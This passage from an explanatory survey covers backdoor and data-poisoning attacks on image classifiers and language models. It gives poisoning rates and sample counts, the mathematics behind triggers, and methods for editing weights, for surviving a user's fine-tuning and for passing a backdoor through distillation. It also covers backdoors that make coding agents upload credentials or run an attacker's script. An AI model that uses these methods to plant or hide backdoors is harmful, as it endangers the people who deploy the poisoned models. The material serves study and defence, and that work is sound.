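Dao and colleagues attribute the failures to memorisation, since a model that has learned a single image of a phone does not recognise a real phone from another side. The balls and phones were less reliable even with photographs, probably because they varied in size and position, whereas sunglasses and beards are always in the same place on a face. Gu and colleagues' model did respond to a real Post-it note after training on pasted squares, but a flat yellow square looks much the same from most directions.

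Other results are more favourable to the attacker. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes a backdoor in object detectors whose trigger is a spatial relationship between objects instead of a visual pattern. The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time in four videos with varied lighting, angles and distances, and about 5% less often in two videos with more extreme angles and longer distances. Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 warped pictures on a screen and photographed them with a phone. Their trigger still worked in 96% of the photographs, though this tests the effect of the camera more than that of road conditions.

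Physical triggers also have a practical drawback. *FIGhost* (2025), a study of triggers on traffic signs, points out that a sticker affects every passing vehicle that runs the backdoored model, and that somebody has to go back to remove it.

### Compression

Common picture formats such as JPEG save space by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice. Many invisible triggers consist of such detail, so compression can remove them. Compression can happen before training, when a publisher stores a poisoned dataset, or after deployment, when a camera saves a picture.

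Li, Chen and Chen compressed both poisoned and benign pictures before training. On CIFAR-10 with one common network, a trigger made of small changes to fine detail then had an attack success rate of 12.5%. A trigger with no effect can score 10% on ten classes, so the attack may have barely worked. The trigger that reduces the number of colour levels reached 44.2%, and warping reached 77.6%. With another network, warping reached only 16.7%, so its advantage is not reliable.

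Compressing inputs after deployment has had mixed results against triggers. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) found signs that the trigger of one attack on a pretrained image model stopped working at JPEG quality 20, on a scale where 100 is best. *BadDet+* (2026) reports only a modest effect on a backdoor in object detectors, mainly at compression levels that already harmed the detection of ordinary objects. A user who compresses every input may therefore disable a faint trigger by accident, but cannot count on this to stop a visible sticker.

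### Triggers in text

In text, T usually inserts something, and the simplest trigger is a rare word. Like a patch, it is fixed and easy to learn, and it is easy to spot if it doesn't fit the sentence. A whole phrase can read more naturally. Text has no real equivalent of blending at α = 0.1, because a word is either in the sentence or not.

An attacker can also rewrite the whole sentence in a style such as old-fashioned English. The style is the same for every input, but the words that change depend on the sentence.

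One of the normally trained models in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Adding the word "tomatoes" could reverse its classification of 90% of the test reviews.

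## Attacks by a dataset publisher

An attacker who publishes a dataset starts from an ordinary collection D of labelled examples. They alter some of the examples and leave the rest alone. In the most common version, each chosen picture x becomes T(x) and its label becomes the target label. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, write D_m for the altered examples and D_b for the benign ones. The published dataset and its poisoning rate are then

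D_p = D_m ∪ D_b and r = |D_m| / |D|

The user trains on D_p in the normal way, minimising the total loss, with settings that the attacker does not know in advance. Some attackers keep the originals and add poisoned copies, which makes the dataset larger. Adding 5,000 copies to 50,000 pictures therefore gives a poisoning rate of 9.1%, not 10%.

### A model with two features

A very small model shows why honest training picks up the trigger. Logistic regression adds up weighted features to get a score, then converts the score into a probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Suppose that there are two classes, positive and negative, and that the model's score is

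4s + vz

Here s is the content of the input, +1 if positive and −1 if negative. The trigger bit z is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Without the trigger, a positive input scores 4 and has a 0.98 probability of being positive, while a negative input scores −4 and has a 0.02 probability. The weight v starts at zero.

For each training example, logistic regression changes v by the step size times (y − p)z, where y is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. Benign examples have z = 0, so they never change v, however many there are. A poisoned example has negative content, the trigger and a positive label. At first its p is 0.02, so it raises v by 0.98 times the step size. The increases shrink as the model fits the poisoned examples better. At v = 4, the score is 0 and p is 0.5. At v = 8, the score is 4, and the model assigns a triggered negative input a 0.98 probability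 of being positive, the same as for a real positive. Its outputs on benign inputs do not change, because v is multiplied by zero.

The toy model keeps the weight on s fixed, but real training changes it too. Poisoned examples lower this weight because they pair negative content with a positive label, while benign examples raise it. At the start, one poisoned example has about 55 times the effect of one benign example, so a poisoning rate above roughly 1.8% would at first make the model rely less on content. The effect of poisoned examples shrinks as v grows, which helps to explain why a fully trained model can have both a backdoor and normal clean accuracy. The toy model also receives the trigger as an input feature, whereas an image network has to learn to compute it from pixels.

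Networks seem to learn the link between trigger and target label quickly. Zhu and colleagues added a two-layer shortcut to an image network, running straight from the input to the final classifier, and trained the combined network on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. Under five attacks, the shortcut had a higher attack success rate than the main network in the first few passes through the data, but was worse at classifying benign pictures. They think this happens because poisoned pictures share a similar pattern, which a few neurons can connect to the target label, while the benign pictures in a class vary a lot.

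### When poisoning succeeds in theory

The trigger bit z makes the attack especially easy because it is always zero in clean data. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) studied triggers that shift every input by the same amount, including in directions where clean data naturally varies. They found that success depends jointly on the poisoning rate, the size and direction of the shift, and the distribution of the clean data. The best direction for the attacker is the one in which clean examples become rare fastest. If clean data does not vary in some direction, as with z, even a very small shift can work, given enough training data.

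Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, likewise found that triggers work best in directions where the data varies least. They also separated the strength of the trigger in the training data, α, from its strength after deployment, which they held fixed. For one family of linear models, the weight that the trained model gives to the trigger direction is approximately

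h(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C are positive numbers that depend on the data, the poisoning rate and the training settings. The weight rises with α up to √(B/C) and then falls. The toy model shows why. If the poisoned examples have z = 10 instead of z = 1, a weight of v = 0.8 is enough to add 8 to their scores, and training has little reason to raise it further. A deployed trigger with z = 1 then adds only 0.8. Flynn and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in a ResNet-18, a common image network, trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poisoning. Clean accuracy rose with α, because strongly marked examples are easy to fit and interfere less with the rest.

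In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) gave the trigger the same strength in training and after deployment, so a stronger trigger did not backfire in this way. They asked how strong it must be when the attacker poisons a small fraction π of one class. For a linear model, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2). For a model with one additional feature that can adapt to the trigger, it grows only as π^(−1/4). If the attacker poisons 100 times fewer examples, the linear model requires a trigger 10 times as strong, and the adaptive model one about 3.2 times as strong. With statistics taken from handwritten 3s and 8s and 1% of one class poisoned, the same trigger succeeded 97% of the time against the adaptive model and 15% of the time against the linear one. Seddik and Seddik assume that the feature is already aligned with the trigger as closely as possible.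 When they also trained the feature, it reached 60% to 95% of that alignment.

In principle, a single poisoned example can be enough. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove this for attackers who have not seen the clean data but know how much of it there is, how large the inputs can be and how the user will train. The attacker picks a random direction and places one very strong example there. For a linear classifier, the example's length must exceed

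½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

where n is the number of clean examples, R is the greatest length any of them can have, τ limits how closely they line up with the chosen direction, and C is the weight that training gives to errors. If τ is zero, the bound is 1/√C and the size of the dataset does not matter. Otherwise the example has to get longer as n grows, so the attacker makes up for having only one example by making it extreme. Peinemann and colleagues do not study whether anyone would notice it, though in their experiments much shorter examples than the bound requires were enough.

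### Changing the input and the label

In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to pictures from other classes and gives them the target label. Gu and colleagues did this with stop signs, and the same happens in the toy model. The method is efficient because the content of each poisoned picture conflicts with its label, so learning the trigger is the easiest way to reduce the loss.

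In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) tested such an attack at three poisoning rates. They used 8,000 training images from MNIST and 8,000 from Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The trigger was a white 3×3 square in the bottom right corner, and the target was class 0. They trained logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (another method that draws straight boundaries between classes) and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees. For comparison, they gave random wrong labels to the same share of unaltered images.

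| | Attack success rate at 5% poisoning | At 10% | At 20% | Clean accuracy lost at 20%, backdoor (points) | Clean accuracy lost at 20%, random labels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 98.6% | 98.9% | 98.8% | 0.3 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, support vector machine | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, random forest | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 96.7% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 1.0 | 5.0 |
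| Fashion-MNIST, support vector machine | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 99.2% | 100% | 100% | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Random wrong labels reduced the accuracy of the two linear models much more than the backdoor did, even though both attacks mislabeled the same number of images. In the backdoor attack, the model can associate the wrong labels with the white square.

The success rates hardly change between 5% and 20% because they were already near their maximum at 5%, or 400 images. The experiment therefore can't show how few images would have been enough. The setup also favours the attacker because the corner of an MNIST image is normally dark, so pixels there are rarely bright unless the trigger is present. For the two linear models, Khan and Abusaqer also rescaled each pixel by how much it varied across the training set. This makes a pixel that is nearly always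 dark stand out more when it is bright, and it stands out even more when fewer images have the square.

A person who looked through these datasets would probably notice the attack. Class 0 has about 800 genuine images. A poisoning rate of 5% adds 400 images from other classes, so a third of the images labelled 0 are mislabelled. At 20%, two thirds are. Anyone who opened the folder for the target class would see shirts mixed with shoes and bags that all have a white square in the same corner. Lower rates and fainter triggers make the attack harder to see, but each poisoned image still has a label that doesn't match its content.

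### Changing only the input

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves the labels unchanged, so each label still matches its picture. Goldblum and colleagues also use the term for poisoning without a trigger, where the attacker alters pictures so slightly that they still look correctly labelled.

The toy model shows why this is harder. The poisoned example now has positive content and a positive label, so the model already gives that label a probability of 0.98 when v is zero. As a result, the example pushes v up about 55 times less strongly than a dirty-label example does. The gap is smaller early in training, before the model has learned to rely on content. Some attackers also distort the picture so that its content is harder to recognise, which makes the model rely more on the trigger.

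Yang and colleagues instead used their statistically unusual checkerboard, which they designed without training a model. They altered 20 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered dataset gave the target label to 95.7% of triggered pictures from other classes, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on clean data. Its accuracy on clean images was 94.6%, compared with 94.1% for the clean model. With only one altered training image, the attack succeeded 74.4% of the time.

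Other datasets took more effort. These are the results with the same trigger strength in training and testing:

| Dataset | Altered images | Share of all images | Share of the target class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 50 | 0.1% | 10% | 96.4% |
| CelebA-8 (faces) | 20 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 100% |
| IN-100 (100 ImageNet classes) | 520 | 0.4% | 40% | 83.8% |

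On IN-100, the attacker had to alter 520 images, two fifths of the target class, and change pixel values by up to 16. With 460 altered images, the success rate fell to 59.2%. The attack was also weaker against a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, where 20 images gave a success rate of only 35.8% and 100 images gave 53.6%. Yang and colleagues suggest that transformers need more data to learn from scratch, and their transformers were also less accurate on benign images.

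Their results partly support Flynn and colleagues' finding about training strength. On CIFAR-10, training triggers with strengths of 4 and 10 had almost the same success rate, 95.9% and 95.7%, when the test trigger had a strength of 10. A publisher could therefore have used the fainter trigger in the dataset without lowering the success rate. On IN-100, however, increasing the training trigger's strength from 12 to 16 raised the success rate from 89.2% to 98.1% when the test trigger had a strength of 24.

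An inspector who compared labels with pictures would find nothing wrong, because the pictures of planes are correctly labelled "plane". They would have to notice the pattern, which is in 20 of the 5,000 pictures in the class. The attack on IN-100 gives an inspector many more chances to notice it, since 520 of the 1,300 pictures in the target class contain the same pattern.

### Changing only the label

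In label-only poisoning, the attacker changes the labels but not the pictures. This suits an attacker who labels pictures that the user already has, such as a paid annotator. The attack is impossible in the toy model because no training example contains the trigger, so z is always zero and v never changes. It can work on real pictures because a trigger made of pixels is not a separate feature, and some ordinary pictures slightly resemble it. The attacker can relabel pictures chosen to train the network toward predicting the target label when the trigger is present.

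Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, found such pictures with a method called FLIP, which has three steps. The attacker first trains a model of their own on a conventional dirty-label dataset and saves its weights at many points along the way. Next they search for labels for the clean pictures that would move the weights in the same way. At this stage the labels are "soft", meaning that a picture can be partly a truck and partly a deer. If one training step takes the attacker's model from θₖ to θₖ₊₁, and the same step with clean pictures and soft labels leads to φₖ₊₁, the search tries to reduce

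‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖²

A value of zero would mean the new labels had exactly the same effect as the triggered pictures. Finally, the attacker ranks the pictures by how much higher their soft labels score a wrong class than the right one, and changes the labels of the highest-ranked pictures.

Jha and colleagues tried three triggers on CIFAR-10: a faint wave pattern across the whole picture, small black-and-white patches in the four corners, and three altered pixels. The attack was meant to make a network classify triggered pictures of one class, such as trucks, as another, such as deer. The table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, on triggered pictures of the first class for a ResNet-32 network.

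| Labels changed (of 50,000) | 150 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave pattern | 12.4 | 54.9 | 87.2 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Corner patches | 28.4 | 95.3 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| Three pixels | 3.3 | 6.0 | 10.8 | 21.2 | 29.9 |

With the wave pattern, clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.7% after 1,000 changes and to 89.9% after 1,500. This loss is larger than in Yang and colleagues' clean-label attack, as expected when a thousand or more ordinary pictures have wrong labels. The attack was weaker against other networks, where 1,000 changes gave a success rate of 81.2% with a ResNet-18 and 48.0% with a VGG-19, an older design. These figures are for an attacker who knows the user's architecture and training data, although Jha and colleagues report that the method still works without full knowledge of either.

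Dey and Islam repeated part of this experiment in 2026. With 1,500 changed labels, they obtained 99.7% for the wave pattern, in line with the original result, but only 32.4% for the patch trigger, where Jha and colleagues had reported 99.9%. The two teams may have used different patch triggers. Jha and colleagues describe a 3×3 patch in each corner, while Dey and Islam's trigger changed nine pixels in total.

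The changed labels were concentrated in particular classes. In the attack on trucks, 1,297 of the 1,500 changed labels were on pictures of trucks, and 1,209 of the new labels were "deer". An inspector would see no triggers, but about one in five of the pictures labelled "deer" would show something else, usually a truck. Automatically checking labels against content could reveal these mismatches, although some might pass for ordinary annotator mistakes.

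### Share or number

Adding enough clean data can stop the attack if the attack needs poisoned examples to make up a certain share of the training set, but not if it needs only a certain number of them.

The toy model can behave either way. Suppose that the user goes through the data once, adjusting v after each example with a step size of 0.1. It takes about 620 poisoned examples to bring v to 8, and it makes no difference whether the dataset also contains ten thousand benign examples or ten million. Now suppose instead that the user minimises the average loss plus a penalty, λv²/2, which discourages large weights. The final value of v then satisfies

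v(1 + e^(v−4)) = r/λ

and only the poisoning rate r matters. If r is just high enough to give v = 8, a tenth of that rate gives v = 5.9 and the trigger still works, with a probability of 0.87 instead of 0.98. A hundredth of it gives v = 3.1, and the model goes back to labelling triggered negative inputs correctly.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used amounts of text proportional to model size, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, the short pieces into which a language model divides text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each dataset. Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase and a stretch of random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce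 gibberish after the trigger. They also tried half or double the usual amount of text in some runs, and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of 50 as success, and perplexity rose by more than 200 in the poisoned models. The attack was no weaker on the largest model than on the smallest, although the 250 documents' share of the tokens was more than 20 times smaller (0.00016% compared with 0.0035%).

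Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they continued training an existing 6.9-billion-weight model so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack had similar success rates on models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples. But when many poisoned examples arrived in the same training step, the model needed more of them. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. The backdoor weakened slowly when they went on training with clean text only, so later clean data can weaken a backdoor somewhat even if adding clean data to the original mixture does not.

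Seddik and Seddik present their theory as a possible explanation of this result, but it explains the result only in part. In their model, the trigger still has to get stronger as the poisoned share falls. Twenty times as much clean data would require a trigger about twice as strong, compared with 4.5 times as strong in a linear model. They also analyse training on unlimited data, where it is meaningful to specify the share of poisoned examples but not their number.

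Later experiments support the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies widely. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model that carries out software tasks by running commands. When the system date was in 2026, the backdoor made the model run an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials. In 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and benign examples separately and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up nearly half the data. Runs with about 1,000 or more often succeeded, but not always. In four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, the backdoor worked between 23% and 99.7% of the time.

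The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor ran the malicious command on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, only 7 of 27 did.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that far fewer poisoned examples are enough when fine-tuning trains only a small set of added weights. With a 1.5-billion-weight model, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time with 19 poisoned examples and more than 90% of the time with 23. A 7-billion-weight model needed 15 or fewer, so here too the larger model was easier to poison.

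The gibberish attack also produces about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more difficult backdoor, which makes a command-running assistant download and execute the attacker's script. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data to train each model to be an assistant. Many of the poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary technical prose, so they had no conversation format for an inspector to filter out, although they still contained the attacker's command. The more effective of the two triggers was a file path containing a certain company's name.

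With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the finished assistant with 0.6 billion weights ran the script at least once in 32 attempts for 13.1% of triggered requests. The rate was 51.9% at 1.7 billion weights and 92.7% at 4 billion. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the rate was only 10.5% in the largest model. All three models had trained on the same 100 billion tokens, with the same amount of poison, so the differences between them must come from their size. The poison came to 100 million tokens, far more than the roughly 420,000 in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiments. The largest model still ran the script occasionally when Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 0.0005% of the text, or about 500,000 tokens.

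However, *ToxScreen* (2026) compares several kinds of backdoor in language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights and finds no consistent relationship between a model's size and how easy it is to poison. A backdoor that causes wrong classifications worked nearly every time in the models with 1 billion and 4 billion weights, but only 2% to 15% of the time in one with 8 billion. The 8-billion-weight model was still among the easiest to poison with a backdoor that stops it from refusing harmful requests.

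## Attacks by a model publisher

A dataset publisher depends on the user's training to create the backdoor. A model publisher runs the training and can keep adjusting the model until the backdoor works. The attacker wants correct answers on benign inputs and the target label on triggered ones, and a model publisher can write both aims into the loss:

θ* = argmin_θ Σᵢ [L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ L(f_θ(T(xᵢ)), η(yᵢ))]

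The first term measures the model's mistakes on benign inputs. The second measures how far the model is from giving the target label when the trigger is present, and λ sets the weight of this second term.

For an attacker who only poisons a dataset, the poisoning rate determines λ. A model publisher can choose any λ and add the trigger to every picture, because no user will look through the training images. The publisher can also measure clean accuracy and attack success rate after each run, then retrain with other settings. Some attackers train the trigger along with the model, as Doan and colleagues do in *Marksman Backdoor*.

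A publisher may train a backdoor into a model without knowing it. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) mentions attacks on the training code, which add a hidden term to the loss. An honest publisher who runs such code produces a model with a backdoor, even if the training data is clean.

### Editing weights directly

A publisher can also change a finished model's weights without training it further. Hong and colleagues did this with image classifiers in 2021. A neuron is a unit that computes one number inside a network, and many neurons have little effect on the answers to ordinary pictures. Hong and colleagues found such neurons by switching off one neuron at a time and measuring accuracy on about 100 pictures. They then changed the weights so that some of these neurons responded strongly to the trigger and raised the score of the target label.

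Across four datasets, the edited models gave the target label to at least 96% of triggered pictures, and clean accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points. The attack required only 50 to 250 sample pictures. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded every time with 50 pictures, while conventional poisoning required at least 1,000 poisoned examples for a similar result. The editing took a few minutes for small networks and an hour for a large one. For CIFAR-10 and a face dataset, Hong and colleagues also optimised the trigger to suit the network, so some of the success on those two datasets may come from the trigger itself, as in Eggen and colleagues' experiments.

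An attacker who edits weights needs neither the training data nor the computing power to train a model. They can download an honest publisher's model, alter it and upload the copy.

With either method, the user receives a file of weights and no poisoned examples. The user can check the architecture, test the model and read every weight, but a single weight has no obvious meaning. If the publisher names the model they started from, the user can compare the two files. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas their edits change a few groups of weights by a lot. If the publisher trained the model from scratch, the user has no earlier version to compare it with.

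### What fine-tuning does to a trigger

The publisher's main difficulty is that users often fine-tune the models they download. The two-feature model with the score 4s + vz illustrates the possible effects. Here s is the content of the input (+1 or −1), and z is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The publisher releases the model with v = 8.

Suppose first that the user fine-tunes both weights on clean data. Clean examples never change v, so the backdoor weakens only if the training settings include a penalty on large weights. With a step size of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.01 × v²/2, each step reduces v by 0.1%. After about 690 steps, v falls to 4, and the model gives the target label to a triggered negative input with probability only 0.5.

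Now suppose the user discards the last layer, which contains both weights, and trains a new one. The new weight on s grows because the data supports it. The new weight on z stays at its small random starting value, say 0.3, so the trigger barely changes the score.

A real network uses many of the same weights to process the trigger and ordinary content, so fine-tuning on pictures without the trigger can still disturb the backdoor. The effect depends partly on which layers the user trains. Retraining only the last few layers leaves any trigger detector in the earlier layers unchanged.

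For a particular target label to survive a new last layer, the earlier layers have to do more than detect the trigger. Let h(x) be the numbers that the earlier layers pass on, called features, and let g be the user's new last layer. The publisher can train the earlier layers so that a triggered picture has nearly the same features as an ordinary picture x_t of the target class:

h(T(x)) ≈ h(x_t), and so g(h(T(x))) ≈ g(h(x_t))

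Any g the user trains will usually treat the two pictures alike. *BadBone* (2026) describes an earlier attack by Jia and colleagues that works this way. The attack requires the user's task to include a class that x_t belongs to.

Hong and colleagues adjusted some of their edited neurons to be almost inactive on clean data, so that fine-tuning would hardly change the weights leading into them. After five passes of fine-tuning on clean pictures, their backdoors still worked 88% to 100% of the time, depending on the dataset and trigger, compared with 82% to 100% for backdoors made by poisoning. The classes stayed the same, so the backdoors could survive more easily than when a user adapts the model to a new task.

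### From American to Swedish signs

In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues adapted a backdoored model trained on American traffic signs to a new task, classifying Swedish signs. They kept its convolutional layers and retrained the three layers after them from scratch on clean pictures of the Swedish signs. For comparison, they did the same with an American-sign model that had no backdoor. They counted the attack as successful if the Swedish model was accurate on clean signs and inaccurate on triggered ones, so any wrong answer on a triggered sign was enough.

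The three retrained layers had not been trained on triggered images, but the layers kept from the American model still responded to the trigger. In that model, Gu and colleagues had found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present. The same neurons were active on triggered Swedish signs. To strengthen the attack, Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights and biases leading into these neurons by a factor k before the user retrained the model. Average accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

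| American model | Clean Swedish signs | Triggered Swedish signs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Backdoored | 74.9 | 61.6 |
| Backdoored, k = 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 |
| Backdoored, k = 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 |
| Backdoored, k = 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 |
| Backdoored, k = 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 |

The trigger lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points in the honest model and by 13.3 in the backdoored model without strengthening, so the backdoor accounts for about 11 points of the larger drop. The effect was much weaker than in the American model, which assigned the target label to more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger.

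The two-feature model may explain why strengthening helped. When the trigger is present, a new weight of 0.3 on it adds only 0.3 to the score if the earlier layers output 1, but adds 6 if they output 20. Since the new weight is random, this larger contribution may push the score towards any class. Real trigger neurons also respond a little to ordinary pictures, which would explain why clean accuracy fell as k rose.

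Gu and colleagues highlight k = 20 and report a 3% drop in clean accuracy. Their figures show that clean accuracy was 4.4 points lower than the honest model's and 6.6 points lower than that of the backdoored model before strengthening. With k = 10, the model was 20.5 points less accurate than the honest one on triggered signs but only 1.4 points less accurate on clean signs, a loss that a user would have trouble noticing.

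### Planning for the user's fine-tuning

Gu and colleagues adjusted the backdoor after training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dormant Backdoor*, instead take fine-tuning into account during training. At each stage they copy the current weights θ and fine-tune the copy for a few steps on stand-in data:

θ₀ = θ, then θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ − α∇L(θᵢ₋₁)

The gradient ∇L shows how the loss changes with each weight, and α is the step size. The last copy, θ′, is a forecast of the weights after the user's fine-tuning. Li, Wang and colleagues then adjust θ and the trigger δ to reduce

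L(f_θ′(x + δ), y_t) + λ_u L(f_θ′(x), y) + λ_s KL(P_c(x) ‖ P_θ(x))

The first two terms are the two-term loss, calculated with the forecast weights. The third term is calculated with the weights that the publisher will release. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the released model's class probabilities, P_θ, differ from those of an honest model, P_c.

Suppose, for example, that the trigger works only when a certain weight exceeds 5, and that fine-tuning usually raises this weight by about 3. If the publisher releases the model with the weight at 3, the trigger does nothing until the user's own fine-tuning raises the weight to about 6.

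Li, Wang and colleagues tested the attack on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written class names, using ImageNet as stand-in data. The simulated users fine-tuned a small set of added weights on one of five other datasets, with 16 pictures per class. The table compares the attack's success rates, in per cent, with those of an ordinary BadNets backdoor.

| User's dataset | BadNets, before fine-tuning | BadNets, after | Dormant Backdoor, before | Dormant Backdoor, after |
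|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 91.2 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 99.2 |
| Flowers102 | 99.5 | 20.6 | 0.1 | 99.2 |
| Food101 | 99.8 | 40.2 | 0.6 | 99.6 |
| OxfordPets | 99.4 | 57.0 | 0.1 | 99.6 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 97.9 | 63.6 | 0.2 | 99.7 |

Clean accuracy stayed within two percentage points of that of a model without a backdoor. Fine-tuning on one dataset nearly removed BadNets, an ordinary backdoor, but after fine-tuning on another, the backdoor still worked almost two thirds of the time. BadCLIP, an existing attack designed for CLIP, still succeeded 74% to 98% of the time after fine-tuning, but it was already active before fine-tuning, when a user might test for it.

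The attack also worked at least 94% of the time when the user changed the fine-tuning method, the step size or the number of passes through the data. This test used an easier setting, in which the stand-in data came from other classes of the user's own dataset.

When Li, Wang and colleagues left out the third term, the success rate before fine-tuning rose from 0.3% to 99.2%. This is hard to explain, because the term compares the models only on benign pictures and so does not directly stop the trigger from working at that stage. Their choice of target is also puzzling. They argue that a concept such as "dog" has similar features in different datasets, which would let a publisher aim at it without seeing the user's data. But in the experiments the target was the first class of each dataset, and ImageNet has few classes for individual flower species. The results cover only image classification,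 with triggers added digitally.

### A backdoor that needs a visual prompt

In visual prompt learning, a user adapts an image model, called the backbone, without changing its weights. The user trains a pattern, called a visual prompt, and adds it to every image. A label mapping then translates the backbone's original classes into the user's classes.

*BadBone* plants a backdoor in the backbone that activates only when both a visual prompt and the trigger are present. Users make their own prompts on clean data, so the publisher has to train the backbone to work with a prompt that does not exist yet. The publisher does not have to account for weight drift, because the user leaves the backbone unchanged.

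Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that, without a prompt, the trigger succeeded 0.10% of the time in one test, the same rate as in a clean model. After the user adapted the model, the trigger succeeded about 99% of the time on standard image tests. Accuracy on benign images stayed normal.

The publisher needs stand-in data similar in content to the user's data, but not the user's data itself. In one case where the stand-in data was very different, the trigger still worked, but the adapted model was almost useless for its real task, so a user would have rejected it. The attack also depends on the user choosing prompt learning and following the publisher's recommended label mapping. According to Help Net Security, there is no record of the attack outside the laboratory.

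### Copying a model on clean pictures

Users sometimes want a smaller model than the one they downloaded. In knowledge distillation, they train a new model (the student) to imitate the outputs of the downloaded model (the teacher). The student starts with none of the teacher's weights, so a backdoor can reach it only through the teacher's outputs on the user's pictures. If none of those pictures contains the trigger, the student cannot learn the backdoor.

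Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, describe a way around this. Their attacker chooses a trigger that some ordinary pictures already contain. It might be a certain arrangement of light and dark in the bottom right corner. In their notation, φ(x) is the part of picture x that matters, such as that corner. The attacker finds a typical example p* that many pictures resemble, and applies the rule

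R(x) = 1 if d(φ(x), p*) < t, and 0 otherwise

where d measures the difference and t is chosen so that a set share of the pictures meets the rule. The attacker relabels those pictures with the target label, leaves the pixels alone, and trains the teacher. To trigger the backdoor later, they paste p* into any other picture.

Lee and colleagues tried one version with a patch (the "spatial" version) and one with the coarse pattern of brightness across the whole picture (the "frequency" version). They distilled a ResNet-50 teacher into a ResNet-18 student using clean ImageNet pictures. These are the results in per cent:

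| Attack | Teacher, clean accuracy | Teacher, attack success | Student, clean accuracy | Student, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | – | 70.5 | – |
| BadNets patch | 76.5 | 99.1 | 71.0 | 0.1 |
| Blended pattern | 76.0 | 99.9 | 70.4 | 0.1 |
| Warping | 76.2 | 100.0 | 70.8 | 0.1 |
| Spatial version | 73.1 | 100.0 | 68.5 | 96.2 |
| Frequency version | 74.6 | 100.0 | 70.1 | 96.7 |

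This reduces clean accuracy. The spatial version relabelled 5% of the training pictures and the frequency version 3%. If the teacher mislabels the same shares of ordinary test pictures, accuracy should fall by about 3.8 and 2.3 points. The measured losses were 3.6 and 2.1 points. The teacher therefore probably gives the target label to several per cent of ordinary pictures, although only 0.1% belong to that class. A user who counted the labels could notice this, so the backdoor is less well hidden on benign inputs than most.

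Whether a student model learns the backdoor depends on which pictures the user has. In a test with 50 ImageNet classes, the attack succeeded on the student at least 95% of the time if those classes included the target class, and never if they didn't. Lee and colleagues explain that a student without the target class is never trained on the pictures that would teach it the backdoor. Students with quite different architectures still learned the backdoor, with attack success rates of 85% to 96%.

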